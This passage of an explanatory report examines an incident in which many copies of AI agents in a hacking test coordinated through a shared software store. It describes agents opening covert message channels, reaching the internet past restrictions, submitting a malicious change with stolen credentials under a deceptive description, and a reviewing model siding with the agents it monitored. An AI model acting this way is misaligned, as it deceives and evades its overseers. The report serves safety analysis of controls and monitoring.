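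The agents did not correct this mistake in thousands of messages because the grader ran only after an agent had finished, when the agent could no longer observe it. They were much quicker to drop another false theory, that memory shortages were causing their computers to restart, because several agents reported restarts with plenty of memory free. Extra copies contributed new observations about the restarts, but about the grader they mostly repeated the same reading of the same paper.

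The board also has small examples of one copy checking another's plan. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the others to approve or veto the idea. Another vetoed it as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first apparently dropped it. In a different case, an agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. Developers who use copies to check irreversible actions should therefore require a set number of approvals and not treat silence as consent.

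### Common causes and overlapping controls

OpenAI's technical report, also from August 2026, traces the agents' conduct to several shared causes. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. In training, models had sometimes earned rewards for getting around restrictions, and in rare cases they had learned to pass messages through improvised channels. Every copy of a model inherits what the model learned in training, so such a tendency is systematic even if only some copies ever have occasion to act on it.

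The company later built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym, and found that adding the instructions and software used in its ChatGPT product could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. This lowers the risk in each run, but a developer can cancel out the improvement by running more copies. If a hundredfold reduction also applied to AISI's 8.2% rate, which nobody has tested, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action would be 0.8% in ten runs but 56% in a thousand.

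OpenAI recommends several overlapping, independent security controls. Its own controls had depended heavily on the shared software store. Many test environments used the same password for the store, and agents used it both to exchange messages and to reach the internet. Multiplying the controls' failure rates would have underestimated the risk, as with the two programs in the reactor example.

Repeated warnings did not prevent the attack either. An OpenAI team noticed messages between agents in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI blocked the route agents had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way through the same store. More alarms would probably have made little difference,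 because responders did not yet recognize how serious the communication between agents was.

### When the checker resembles the agents

The METR and Redwood researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

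In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless-sounding description. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarized the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another GPT-5.6 Sol agent to review the case, it said the first summary may have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because other agents on the board had approved it. The second reading by the same model made the error worse. The researchers saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, but they could not rule this out.

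### Runs that never become incidents

Incident reports are few, and organizations publish them because something serious happened. If a company has five copies of an agent vote on each payment and the vote stops a bad payment, the company usually has nothing to report. Failures of redundancy are therefore more likely to become public than its successes. A company could correct for this by recording every vote, including the minority proposals, and having people check a random sample of both approved and rejected actions. It could then estimate how often the vote stopped a harmful action and how often it stopped a good one.

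After an incident, investigators could restore an agent to the moment before its harmful action and sample its next step many times. A vote would probably have prevented the action if 5 out of 100 samples chose it, but not if 95 did. Wijk and colleagues could not have done this for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but made up only about one in twenty of the agents involved.
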